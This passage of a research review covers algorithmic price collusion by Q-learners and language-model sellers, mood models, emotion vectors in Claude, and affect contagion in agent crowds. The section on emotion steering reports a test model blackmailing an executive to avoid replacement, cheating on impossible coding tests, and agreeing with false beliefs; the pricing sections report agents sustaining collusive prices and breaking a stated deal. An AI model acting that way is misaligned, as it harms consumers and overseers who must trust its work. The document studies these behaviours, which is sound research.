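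Here s is the previous pair of prices, a is the price the seller charged, and s′ is the new pair. The last term is the best value available from s′. The learning rate α (0.15 in the main experiment) sets how far the entry moves, and the discount factor δ (0.95) sets how much future profit counts. A price that earns a lot today but leads to a price war should therefore end up with a low value. The sellers choose prices at random at first and gradually shift to whichever price has the highest value. They have no information about demand and no instruction to cooperate.

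Calvano and colleagues measured the result with a profit-gain index, which is actual profit minus competitive profit, divided by monopoly profit minus competitive profit. If the sellers earn 32.03 each, the index is:

(32.03 − 22.29) / (33.75 − 22.29) = 9.74 / 11.46 = 0.85

That was the average over 1,000 sessions of the main experiment. Other settings for learning and exploration gave averages between 0.70 and 0.90. The index fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. Learning was slow, typically taking hundreds of thousands of periods.

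### After a forced price cut

A high index doesn't explain why the sellers keep their prices up. To find out, Calvano and colleagues waited until the strategies had settled, forced one seller to undercut the other for a single period, and then let both return to their learned strategies.

When one seller was forced to undercut its rival, the rival cut its own price in the next period. The first seller also cut its price again in that period, although the rival's price had still been high when it chose. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. When both sellers had been charging 1.78, the rival dropped its price to about 1.54 whether the forced cut was large or small. The price war made undercutting unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

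The researchers also removed the conditions that punishment depends on. Sellers with no memory of past prices can't react to a cut, and they priced almost competitively. When the researchers lowered δ to 0.35, so that sellers gave little weight to future profit, the index fell to 0.16. The gaps between the 15 available prices could account for about 0.12 of the remaining 0.16.

Calvano and colleagues concluded that punishment sustains the high prices. After a small forced price cut, both sellers went even lower before their prices recovered. They argue that punishment would explain this further drop, which would be odd if prices were simply drifting back to their usual level.

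### Punishment or incomplete learning

The sellers might also keep prices high because they never learned that undercutting is profitable. Q-learning updates only the estimated value of the price a seller has just charged. If a seller tries a low price a few times while its rival's price is also low, it will estimate a low value for that price and may never try it again as random exploration fades.

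John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found evidence for this kind of explanation in short-sighted sellers, whose high prices can't depend on fear of a future price war. Prices became competitive once the program also updated its value estimates for prices the sellers hadn't charged. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied that those sellers explored mechanically, and that sellers exploring at random do learn to collude. High prices can evidently arise with or without punishment. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) derives conditions under which Q-learners hold a high price without punishment, and others under which they punish. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes algorithms that reach high prices without retaining enough information to make a threat.

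Results conflict on whether more exploration, which might remedy incomplete learning, prevents collusion. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites work in which Q-learners that explored enough didn't collude, whereas Calvano's index tended to be highest when exploration was extensive.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) show in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* that forcing a seller to cut its price doesn't settle whether sellers keep prices high by punishing price cuts. They trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the same market and then switched learning off. A forced cut produced the same price war and recovery as before, and it was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But when they forced a seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival cut its price in 960 of the pairs, much as if the seller had undercut it.

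In 914 pairs, every possible combination of last period's prices eventually led to the same stable prices or the same repeating cycle of prices. Prices in those pairs would recover after any disturbance, so the recovery isn't evidence of a rule against undercutting. Even pairs with random tables returned to their starting prices 70% of the time, although they took longer.

The decisive test is whether any plan of price cuts would earn a seller more against a rival whose strategy is fixed. Such a plan should exist if the sellers have merely failed to learn, but not if punishment sustains the price. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the most profitable plan exactly and found that it would raise a seller's profit by 17.5% on average. Both sellers were already playing their best response in only one of 1,024 pairs. In five pairs trained until their strategies had stabilised, as in the original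 study, the average gain was still 10.4%.

Calvano and colleagues reported that in about half of their sessions, both sellers were choosing the most profitable response to each other's strategy along their usual price path. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the difference between the two studies' results to what each study checked. They read the earlier calculation as covering only a single price change, not a longer plan.

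I think the newer study is more convincing. Its test is demanding, since the best plan requires complete knowledge of the rival's table, which a real competitor wouldn't have. But the issue is whether the threat of punishment makes undercutting unprofitable, and for these sellers it does so only for the simplest kind of undercutting. The price war is real and would deter a seller that considered a single cut, but the sellers fail to find a more profitable plan because their learning is incomplete.

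### Language models as sellers

Language models need no long training period in the market, which makes them more practical for setting prices. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents in Calvano's market for 300 periods. Each agent received both sellers' prices and its own sales and profit for the last 100 periods, along with plans and insights it had written for itself. Its prompt included an instruction to maximise long-run profit, but not the demand formula or the fact that the competitor was a computer. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

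The researchers compared two prompts that differed only in a few lines. The first told the agent not to take actions that "undermine profitability". The second encouraged it to experiment and reminded it that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Over 21 runs with each, both prompts produced prices above the competitive level. The first brought total profits close to the monopoly level, while the second gave an average profit of 28.6, an index of about 0.55. Agents with the first prompt also answered, when asked, that lower prices sell more, so the reminder gave the other agents no new information.

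When the researchers added to the second prompt that early profit is preferable to late profit, prices hardly changed, although a less patient seller should have more reason to undercut. The agents' plans became 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars, perhaps because any mention of the future leads a model to give it more weight.

The agents rarely wrote about price wars. Of 88,419 sentences in the plans from the main experiment, 239 contained the phrase, and 221 of those were about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affect prices, the researchers returned to earlier points in the runs, deleted an agent's insights, and replaced its plans with either a warning about price wars or a plan to undercut. Agents given the warning charged 0.039 more on average, and those given the plan to undercut charged 0.038 less. The researchers deleted the insights in both cases, so the deletion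 can't explain the difference. The effect is small next to the gap of 0.45 between the competitive and monopoly prices, but it shows that a written expectation of a price war can influence a price.

Fish and colleagues also found that agents tended to charge less after their competitor did, which they call consistent with reward and punishment. The response was weak. With the first prompt, when a competitor's price was 10 cents lower, the agent's price in the next period was about 1 cent lower.

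Like GPT-4, GPT-5.2 set high prices. In February 2026, the researchers repeated the experiment with the newer model and the first prompt. Average profit was 27.19, an index of 0.43.

### Price wars on paper and in practice

In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) tested for punishment more directly. They copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price by 10%, and compared its rival's next price with that rival's price in the original market. Both markets used the same random seeds, so any difference should come from the cut, apart from some noise in the models' answers.

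They also calculated that a seller trying only to maximise its current profit, not to punish a rival, would match 29% to 44% of the rival's price cut, depending on the prices. A response counts as punishment only if it is significantly larger than that. The correlation in Fish's data is well below this range, so by itself it isn't evidence of punishment, though the two measurements aren't directly comparable.

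Only one of the nine prompted pricing agents, GPT-5.2, punished a rival's price cut, which it did by matching the cut almost exactly. Most of the agents that wrote about price wars never fought one. Even with GPT-5.2, only two of eight sessions had cartel-like prices, and it was unclear whether the cut made or lost money.

Many agents' prices depended on the currency unit. Multiplying every amount by ten does not change the best strategy, but it moved the prices of Qwen3-8B agents from far above the monopoly level to about equal to it. Those agents were evidently following a rule of thumb about numbers.

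Tran and Yu also trained a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, by reinforcement learning against two kinds of scripted rival. Against a rival that copied its last price, the model learned to keep its price high but never learned to punish price cuts. Against a rival that undercut it, the model learned to match the cuts. Agents trained against either rival could earn nearly the full monopoly profit when paired with a copy of themselves, with an index of 0.96. But only those trained against the undercutting rival could enforce the high price, and only in four of nine training runs when the cut was 10%. An observer who saw only prices and profits therefore couldn't tell whether the agents would punish a price cut.

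### When the sellers differ

Real competitors probably won't all use the same model and prompt. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, ran markets of four sellers using the cheapest current model from each of four companies. Each combination had 20 runs of 200 periods. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

| Sellers | Profit-gain index | Average price |
|---|---|---|
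| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 |

Most of the GPT sellers' markets drifted so far above the monopoly price that customers stopped buying, so their negative index doesn't mean that they competed. Mixing models had no consistent effect on collusion. Mixed markets with Gemini tended to have a higher index than the average of the same models' single-model markets, while the market with one seller of each model had a lower one. None of these differences is significant after correcting for seven comparisons.

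Lee's sellers also punished undercutting less often over time. Gemini and Claude agents cut their prices after about half of new undercuts in the first 30 periods, but after only about a fifth later on. DeepSeek agents mentioned price wars in 53% of their notes, but answered only 31% of late undercuts with a price cut.

Other experiments found that differences between sellers lower prices considerably. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), two patient DeepSeek-R1 agents charged 22% more than the competitive level. This premium fell to 10% when one agent was short-sighted, to 7% when one had less market data, and to between 2% and 8% when one was a Q-learner. The premium was 36% with three patient agents, but only 3% with five. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one barely changed the premium.

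Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a more competitive market, where all customers buy from the cheapest seller. Most standard learning algorithms eventually reached competitive prices there. Language-model agents could keep prices high against copies of themselves when they set a price every period after seeing the full history of rival prices. They moved towards competitive prices when they instead updated a range of possible prices every 25 periods, using summaries of past results.

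Prompts can also make collusion more reliable. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), ordinary agents charged high prices on average, but their prices fluctuated. After an automatic procedure revised their prompts, the agents held prices steady, even in markets with different demand.

In several mixed markets, one seller kept its price high and another profited by charging slightly less. Gemini did the most to raise prices in Lee's markets, but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek when paired with them. In Fish's experiment, agents with the second prompt undercut those with the first and earned more. Bichler and colleagues saw one agent set a high price while another learned to sell just below it. If the higher-priced sellers had been enforcing a high price, undercutting them should have been unprofitable.

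There is much less evidence from real markets. Lee cites a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues, which found that margins in local two-station markets rose after both stations had adopted pricing software, but not after only one had. That was before language models were setting prices. According to Keppo and colleagues, companies started using language models for pricing too recently for large-scale public data to exist.

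### What the sellers expect of each other

Calvano's sellers do fairly well on the behavioural tests that Anagnou and Salge propose for norms. Their behaviour becomes stable, different sessions end on different prices, and the high prices mostly disappear when the sellers can't remember a price cut and so can't punish it.

A norm should also survive a change of partner, but these habits don't. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired each trained seller with a stranger from another run, a price-based index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Unlike agents in the naming game, these sellers learn something that works only with one partner. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso call it a convention that the pair keeps, which seems about right. But Lewis's definition requires each seller to prefer conforming as long as the other does, and a better plan than conforming was nearly always available.

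All of Lee's Gemini language-model sellers opened at exactly 3.00, and in four of the 20 all-Gemini markets they stayed there, earning less than half the competitive profit. In their notes, the agents called this a stable cooperative equilibrium. But they would have matched at 3.00 without any contact, because each chose that opening price independently, so the matching prices don't show that they shared a rule.

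Bicchieri's definition of a social norm requires sellers to believe that others will keep their prices high and think they should too. A Q-learner's table contains something like the first belief, because the value it records for a price cut depends on what usually follows. The implanted warnings in Fish's experiment show that language models can act on a similar forecast. But a seller can expect a price war without expecting disapproval, because a rival may cut its price simply to win back customers. None of these experiments shows that a seller believes it ought to keep its price high, or that its rivals think so. By this definition, even human sellers who collude tacitly may not be following a norm.

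Sellers that can talk have a better chance of forming a norm, because they can state a rule. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents with a communication channel sometimes agreed to fix prices from the start, without being prompted to. But agents don't always follow the rules they state. In a simulated vending business run by the testing company Andon Labs, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price by email and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). A seller that gave up profit to punish such a breach, even though it had lost no customers to it, would be stronger evidence of a norm.

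## Affect-like states inside a single agent

An agent can pass on a mood only if it has one. In a reinforcement learner, mood could be a single number that a programmer adds to the learning rule, but in a language model, researchers have to search the network for something that has the same function.

### Mood as a running average of surprises

*Interaction between emotional state and learning underlies mood instability* (Eldar and Niv, 2015) models human mood with a small addition to ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent learns what reward to expect, and a surprise is the difference between the reward it gets and the reward it expected. Mood is a running average of recent surprises, and it affects learning by changing how large the next reward seems.

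In each round, the agent calculates:

perceived reward = r × f^m

surprise = perceived reward − v

new v = v + a × surprise

new h = h + b × (surprise − h)

new m = tanh(new h)

Here r is the actual reward, v is the reward the agent expects, and h is the running average of surprises. Mood, m, is h squeezed into the range from −1 to 1. *Navigating Uncertainty* gives tanh as the squeezing function. The step sizes a and b set how quickly expectations and mood change. The mood bias f sets how mood affects the perceived reward. If f is 1, mood has no effect. If f is above 1, rewards seem larger in a good mood and smaller in a bad one.

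Suppose that a win pays 1 and a loss pays 0, and that the agent starts in a neutral mood and expects 0.5. With f = 2, a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, a short run goes like this:

| Round | Outcome | Mood before | Perceived reward | Surprise | Mood after | Expected reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Win | 0.00 | 1.00 | +0.50 | +0.24 | 0.60 |
| 2 | Win | +0.24 | 1.19 | +0.59 | +0.39 | 0.72 |
| 3 | Loss | +0.39 | 0.00 | −0.72 | −0.15 | 0.57 |
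| 4 | Loss | −0.15 | 0.00 | −0.57 | −0.35 | 0.46 |
| 5 | Win | −0.35 | 0.79 | +0.33 | −0.02 | 0.52 |

The agent values the same win at 1.19 in round 2, when it is in a good mood, and at only 0.79 in round 5. Its expectations also swing more widely than they would without the mood bias. After two wins, it expects 0.72 instead of 0.68.

Such an agent's mood and expectations may never stabilize. Eldar and Niv simulated 500 rounds in which the reward was always exactly 10. With no mood bias, the agent learned to expect 10 and its mood returned to neutral. With the mood-bias parameter f set to 1.2, its mood and expectations kept oscillating. A good mood makes the agent expect more than 10, so the reward falls short once the mood fades. The bad mood that follows makes it expect too little, so the reward then exceeds its expectation and its mood improves again.

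Experiments on people give the model some support. Eldar and Niv had 56 participants play slot machines before and after a draw in which they won or lost $7. Participants prone to unstable moods later preferred machines they had first played after winning the draw, or before losing it, over others with similar odds. Those with steadier moods showed no such bias. *A mechanistic account of serotonin’s impact on mood* (Michely, Eldar and colleagues, 2020) found a similar preference in 64 volunteers, half of whom were taking an antidepressant, though the clear effect of winning was in the drug group.

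Mood may also be useful to a learner. *Mood as Representation of Momentum* (Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an animal that finds more fruit than expected on several trees in a row. The cause is probably something general, such as rain, so the animal should raise its expectations of the next tree. A good mood has roughly this effect, and an artificial learner could benefit from mood for the same reason.

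An agent built on these equations would pass the first two tests for a mood by design. If b is 0.1, the running average takes about seven rounds to halve once the surprises stop, so the state outlasts its trigger. The mood also scales every reward, so good luck at one task changes how the agent values another. But the equations model people, and ordinary reinforcement learners, such as the Q-learning sellers, have no mood variable unless a programmer adds one.

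### Finding emotion vectors in Claude

Language models may pick up something related from human writing. Representing that a customer is angry helps a model predict what the customer will write next. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for such representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic.

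The researchers began with 171 words for emotions, from "happy" to "desperate". For each word, the model wrote short stories about a character who felt that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. The researchers fed the stories into the model and recorded its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network produces for every token (a word or part of a word). For each emotion, they averaged the activations over all its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. The result is that emotion's vector, a direction in the space of possible activations. Finally, they removed from each vector the main patterns that also appeared in emotionally neutral text.

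A vector made this way might only detect emotional vocabulary. In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) questioned whether earlier studies of emotion in language models had found a response to emotional meaning or to words like "devastated". Sofroniew and colleagues have a good answer to this objection, because their story instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms. They also tested prompts that differed only in a number. In one, a user feels great after taking some Tylenol and asks for help getting more. When the dose rose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became much more active just before the model's reply, although the user's wording stayed cheerful.

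The main direction in which the vectors differ correlates with human ratings of valence at 0.81, and the next with ratings of arousal at 0.66. The researchers don't find this surprising and treat it as a sanity check, since much simpler models of word meaning might show a similar pattern.

### What happens when researchers add an emotion

The researchers tested whether a vector that tracks emotion also affects what the model does. They used steering, which means adding the vector to the model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model runs.

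The researchers first measured the model's preferences by having it choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and converting its choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a 212-point increase raises an activity's chance of being chosen from 50% to about 77%. This was a strong intervention, though, since the added vector was half as large as the model's typical activations.

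Much weaker steering was enough to change the model's behaviour. In one test, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from the company's emails that another AI system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The researchers used an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version was too likely to recognise the test. Without steering, this early version blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs.

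A second test used programming tasks that no honest solution could pass. One asked for a function that adds up a list of numbers faster than is realistically possible. The lists in the tests happened to contain evenly spaced numbers, so the model could cheat with a formula that works only for such lists. The table gives the results for vectors at one twentieth of the typical size of the activations:

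| Steering | Runs with blackmail | Runs with cheating on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Add "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Subtract "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Subtract "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Add "calm" | 0% | 0% |

Across seven such programming tasks, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% with strong steering against desperation to about 70% with strong steering towards it.

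Adding and subtracting the same vector had opposite effects, so general disruption of the model is an unlikely explanation. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the model does not simply behave worse when its state is unpleasant. Moderate anger increased blackmail, but extreme anger led the model to tell the whole company about the affair and so lose its leverage. Subtracting "nervous" also increased blackmail, and the model then showed fewer moral reservations. In a separate test, adding "calm", "happy" or "loving" made the model more likely to agree with users' false beliefs.

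The emotion didn't always show in the text. When the researchers subtracted "calm", the model's output included capitals and a question about whether it was supposed to cheat. When they added "desperate", the model could cheat just as often while its reasoning stayed composed and methodical. Checking those transcripts for worried language would not have revealed the cause. Another agent on the same project would see suspicious code, which it might copy, but no sign of desperation.

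Steering shows what effects a vector can have, but there is weaker evidence about how much it contributes without steering. In one unsteered run, the "desperate" vector became more active as the model's attempts failed, and less active once the cheat had passed the tests. Across six versions of the blackmail prompt, with 50 runs each, the vector also tended to be more active on the versions that produced more blackmail. But six prompts are very few, and a more threatening prompt could increase both the vector's activity and the blackmail without one causing the other. Sofroniew and colleagues also expect many other representations to contribute to such behaviour.

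### Whose emotion is it?

The vectors respond in the same way to the emotions of a user, a character in a story, and the Assistant, the character that the model plays in conversation, so they aren't specific to Claude. In dialogues, the model uses one set of directions for whoever is speaking and another for the other party. These directions stayed much the same when the researchers replaced the human and the AI with two people.

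This supports a sceptical reading, in which the model represents what a character feels, much as a novelist does, and has no emotional state of its own. On that view, Claude is also a character, and the model represents its desperation in the same way.

Sofroniew and colleagues accept most of this but reply that the model works by playing the Assistant, so its representations of the Assistant's emotions affect what it does. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's feelings shape the performance. The reply seems right about conduct, because an AI agent playing a desperate assistant, unlike a novelist's character, can take real actions such as sending an email.

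Nicole Rust's essay in The Transmitter, *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?*, considers whether these states are trivial by-products of words that often occur together, such as "rainy" and "sad". The steering results are strong evidence against that. If a represented emotion changes an agent's decisions, it doesn't matter for the study of groups whether the emotion belongs to the model or to the character it plays.

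### What carries a mood over time

The vectors don't stay active, which is a bigger problem for the idea of a collective mood. They mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the text the model is processing or about to produce, whereas a person who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. If Claude breaks off to write a story about a grieving widow, the vectors track the widow's emotions during the story and may return to the Assistant's situation afterward.

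The researchers looked for a more lasting state. They generated dialogues in which a speaker had one of 15 emotions but might hide it or talk about something else, and trained a classifier to identify the emotion from the model's activations. On new dialogues of the same kinds, it was right 39% to 83% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages that triggered it most strongly contained little recognisable emotion, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. A lasting state might still exist in a form that this method can't detect.

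The model can still behave consistently because a mechanism called attention lets it draw on earlier parts of the text as it produces each new token. In one experiment, a user said that their marriage had been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then described an anniversary party in the same words in both versions. The "happy" vector was clearly less active before the reply in the "really hard" version, because the model had used the earlier sentence to interpret the later ones. An apparently steady mood may therefore be the same emotion, computed again at every step from the same text.

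An agent's mood then lasts only as long as something preserves it, most obviously the conversation history. Deleting the report of a supplier's bankruptcy wouldn't necessarily calm a purchasing agent, because its own wary messages would still be in that history. The agent could well stay wary as it keeps reading them, and that would count as a mood that had outlasted its trigger.

Stored memories can carry a mood from one conversation to the next. A note such as "suppliers have been unreliable, demand payment guarantees" would bring back some of the caution each time the harness put it into the prompt. In the pricing experiments with GPT-4, for example, a sentence about price wars in an agent's saved plans was enough to raise its prices slightly. It is hard to tell a useful lesson from a mood in such a note unless the note also changes unrelated decisions.

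The third possible carrier is the model's weights. The training that turned the base model into an assistant made vectors such as "brooding" and "gloomy" more active just before its replies, and vectors such as "playful" and "enthusiastic" less active. The shift was similar for neutral and distressing questions. This is closer to a temperament than to a mood, because it doesn't follow from any recent event and every copy of the model has it. What happens to an agent can't change the weights unless its developer trains the model on it.

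Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that it may be wrong to expect a persistent state in a model that can recall its past whenever it needs to. That may be true for explaining one agent's behaviour. For a group, where the state is stored matters a lot, because a developer can delete a mood that exists only in text, or accidentally copy it into other agents.

### Fifteen rounds of sad news

In *Large Language Models have Chain-of-Affective*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied how emotional states develop over longer periods in eight model families: GPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi. They gave the models nine psychological questionnaires designed for people, on topics such as depression, aggression and jealousy. The families already differed at the start. GPT models came across as calm and answered consistently, while Grok models scored higher for aggressiveness and varied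 more between trials.

Each model then read 15 sad news items, one per round, and answered questionnaires every three rounds. Scores for depression and negative mood rose at first, levelled off between about rounds 8 and 11, and then fell in several models. Xu and colleagues call these three phases accumulation, overload and "defensive numbing". Scores for aggressiveness, fear, guilt and jealousy hardly changed. They conclude that sad news changes a model's temporary state but not its underlying traits.

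The rise looks real, but the evidence for the phases is weak. Each model was measured only five times, and the numbing phase depends on the difference between the last two measurements. Questionnaires are also a poor guide to what a model will do. Xu and colleagues found that some models' self-reports stayed neutral while the tone of their answers became more negative.

Two further experiments measured behaviour. In the first, models chose what to read in each of ten rounds from ten items with a balanced mix of emotions. They tended to pick negative news, and models that repeatedly chose it became gloomier faster than models that had to read it. This suggests a loop in which gloomy reading leads to gloomier choices. But a preference for dramatic news would produce a similar run of choices even if the model's state didn't affect them.

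The second experiment tested models' skills before and after they read the 15 sad news items. Scores for translation, summarising and answering factual questions typically changed by no more than 1%. Story continuations often improved, most of all for Qwen models. The models had read nothing before the first test, so this improvement might come from having any news to draw on, and the experiment had no group that read 15 neutral items to settle the question. The scores also came from a single language model judge.

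During the long runs of news, the models forgot what had come before, which the researchers call "catastrophic forgetting". To reconstruct each model's state, the researchers used a written profile that summarised its own reports and questionnaire results. A model given a profile that reports high depression scores may well answer the next questionnaire accordingly. Some of the apparent persistence could therefore come from the profile, since it is the kind of stored memory that can carry a mood.

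Xu and colleagues also supplied news throughout the main experiment, so the scores measure how models respond to continuing bad news, not how long the effect lasts afterwards. To measure that, researchers could stop the news after 15 rounds, give the model unrelated work, and compare its decisions with those of a model that had read neutral news. They could then repeat the comparison with the news deleted, and again with the profile deleted as well, to find out which text sustained the effect.

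## How affect-like states pass from one agent to another

An AI agent cannot observe the activity inside another agent's network, so a mood can pass between them only if the first agent expresses it in a form the second can perceive. The second agent must then change its own state, not just write a suitable reply. Researchers have looked for this kind of transfer in a simulated crowd, in pairs of reinforcement learners and in group conversations.

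### A crowd of language models

Durupinar (2026), in *How Affect Propagates Among LLM Agents*, simulated crowds of 10 to 26 agents, mostly using the model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each agent has a fixed personality and two numbers between −1 and 1 for its current valence and arousal. About every three seconds it makes an appraisal, which has four steps:

1. The program works out what the agent can perceive. The agent sees neighbours up to 8 metres away if nothing blocks the view, and hears screams from up to 20 metres. A template turns this into text, such as how many people look fearful and what the nearest three are doing.
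2. The language model reads this text together with the agent's personality, situation, goal, current valence and arousal, and up to six notes about recent events.
3. The model returns a new valence and arousal, a note to remember, and the agent's outward behaviour, which includes a facial expression, a gesture, a sound and a way of moving.
4. The program moves the agent's valence and arousal halfway to the values that the model returned, and makes the new behaviour visible to agents nearby.

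If an agent's valence is 0 and the model returns −0.6, the agent's valence drops to −0.3. If the model returns −0.6 again, it drops to −0.45.

In Durupinar's crowd, alarm spreads only if the model makes one agent express it and another react. Agents never see each other's valence or arousal, and no rule copies these numbers between them. Many earlier crowd simulations had such a rule. In ESCAPES, for example, each agent adopts a blend of its neighbours' emotions.

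Although emotion vectors don't seem to persist, each agent's state lasts, partly because the program stores the agent's valence and arousal and writes them into the next prompt.

### Alarm travelling down a line

In the simplest test of contagion, 26 agents mill about in an 80-metre lane. Their prompts don't describe the place or give any reason to be afraid. Durupinar gave four agents at one end very anxious personalities and a very unpleasant and activated state (valence −0.85, arousal 0.85). The other agents count as alarmed when their valence is negative and their arousal is above 0.35.

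Over 30 runs, alarm started about 1.04 seconds later for each extra metre from the four starting agents, so it spread at about 0.96 metres per second. It covered 63% of the line on average, but individual runs ranged from 19% to 100%. Within 12 metres of the starting agents, 97% of agents became alarmed at some point. The share fell to 69%, 31%, 21% and 15% in the next four 12-metre bands.

The speed is a rough figure because it leaves out the agents that never became alarmed. It's also unclear what determines the speed. If alarm passed to the next neighbour at each appraisal, longer gaps between appraisals should slow the front. When Durupinar increased the typical gap from 3.5 to 6 seconds, the front didn't slow, but the results were noisy, with ten runs per setting.

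The best evidence that the agents influenced each other comes from cutting the channels between them. Agents went on producing expressions, but the program hid some or all of them from the others. Each condition used the same 20 crowds:

| What agents could perceive of each other's expressions | Appraisals in which agents were alarmed |
|---|---|
| Everything | 60% |
| Voices only | 48% |
| Gestures only | 31% |
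| Movement only | 17% |
| Faces only | 16% |
| Nothing | 9% |

The crowds were otherwise identical, so most of the alarm must have come from perceiving other agents. The exact levels matter less, since agents in another set of Gemini runs in the same lane were alarmed in only 23% of appraisals, perhaps because the runs differed in length.

### Catching a feeling or inferring a danger

Voices had the largest effect mainly because agents could hear them from further away and from any direction. Gestures and faces make a fairer comparison, since an agent has to be looking at either one to perceive it. Agents perceived an alarmed gesture in 31% of appraisals and a fearful face in only 7%. They were alarmed in 80% of the appraisals where they perceived the gesture and 60% of those where they perceived the face.

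The model's written reasons for its answers suggest an explanation. It treated a fearful face as somebody's private feeling, but neighbours shielding themselves as evidence of a threat. An agent that sees its neighbours point in alarm may therefore have acquired a false belief about danger, much as a purchasing agent would from a message falsely reporting a bankruptcy. *The Information in Emotion Communication* (2020) argues that emotions in general are signals, and that comparing them to germs is only an analogy.

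The difference could matter to developers because correcting a false belief might be enough to calm agents who are cautious because of it, but a mood that contains no claim can't be corrected this way. The faces-only condition comes closest to a mood passing by itself, although a fearful face is still some evidence of danger. This condition raised alarm only from 9% to 16%.

Agents' personalities also affected whether they responded to others' anger mainly with anger or with fear. In another scenario, 18 agents had to squeeze through a narrow gate, and Durupinar replaced up to four of them with angry provocateurs. In a crowd with disagreeable personalities, the other agents showed anger in 31% of appraisals without provocateurs and 54% with four. In an ordinary crowd, anger rose only from 8% to 14%, while fear rose from 30% to 45%.

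### An epidemic with reinfection

Researchers began using epidemic models to study rumours half a century ago, according to *Emotions spread like contagious diseases*, and now also use them to study how emotions spread among people. Durupinar tested whether such a model also fits a crowd of agents. In the test scenario, an alarm sounds and 24 agents, one of them panicking from the start, leave a building for a safe area outside. Averaged over 20 runs, the share of alarmed agents rose from 5% to 47% within 20 seconds, fell as agents reached safety, and settled at about 22%.

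The model that fitted better has two states, susceptible and infected. An infected individual that recovers becomes susceptible again and can catch the infection a second time. If I is the share infected, it changes according to:

dI/dt = βI(1 − I) − γI

The first term covers new infections, which require an infected individual to meet a susceptible one, and the second covers recoveries. The reproduction number, β/γ, is the average number of others that one infected individual would infect before recovering if everyone else were susceptible.

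Durupinar fitted the model to each run, and the median reproduction number was 1.4. When 10% of agents are alarmed, each alarms an average of 1.4 × 0.9 = 1.26 others before calming down, so alarm spreads. When half are alarmed, each alarms an average of only 0.7 others, so alarm recedes. Alarm levels off when each alarmed agent alarms an average of one other, or 1.4 × (1 − I) = 1, where I is the fraction of agents alarmed. This gives a plateau of 1 − 1/1.4, or about 29%.

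The observed 22% is fairly close to the prediction. The 95% confidence interval for the average plateau runs from 12% to 31%, and individual runs settled anywhere between 0% and 76%. A reproduction number of 1.28 would give 22%. A rival model in which recovered individuals become immune fitted worse because it predicts that alarm eventually dies out. These agents have little basis for immunity, since their six notes cover only the last 15 to 20 seconds.

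A bigger problem is that, with fixed rates, the model predicts a smooth rise from 5% towards a plateau that it never overshoots, whereas the observed share climbed to 47% and then fell by half. Durupinar acknowledges that no single pair of rates reproduces both the rise and the fall. This is probably because the prompt told agents that they would be safe outside, so reaching the safe area would have made them harder to alarm and quicker to calm down.

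A lasting plateau also doesn't require contagion. Hill, Rand and colleagues (2010), in *Infectious Disease Modeling of Social Contagion in Networks*, added a rate a at which susceptible individuals become infected spontaneously:

dI/dt = βI(1 − I) + a(1 − I) − γI

Even without contagion (β = 0), the share of people in a given state settles at a/(a + γ), where a is the rate at which people enter the state spontaneously and γ is the rate at which they leave it. Hill and colleagues applied their model to obesity in a long-running American health study. People became obese at a rate of about 2% a year, plus 0.5 percentage points for each obese contact, and about 4% of obese people a year stopped being obese. At these rates, a third of people would eventually be obese without contagion, compared with 42% in the full model.

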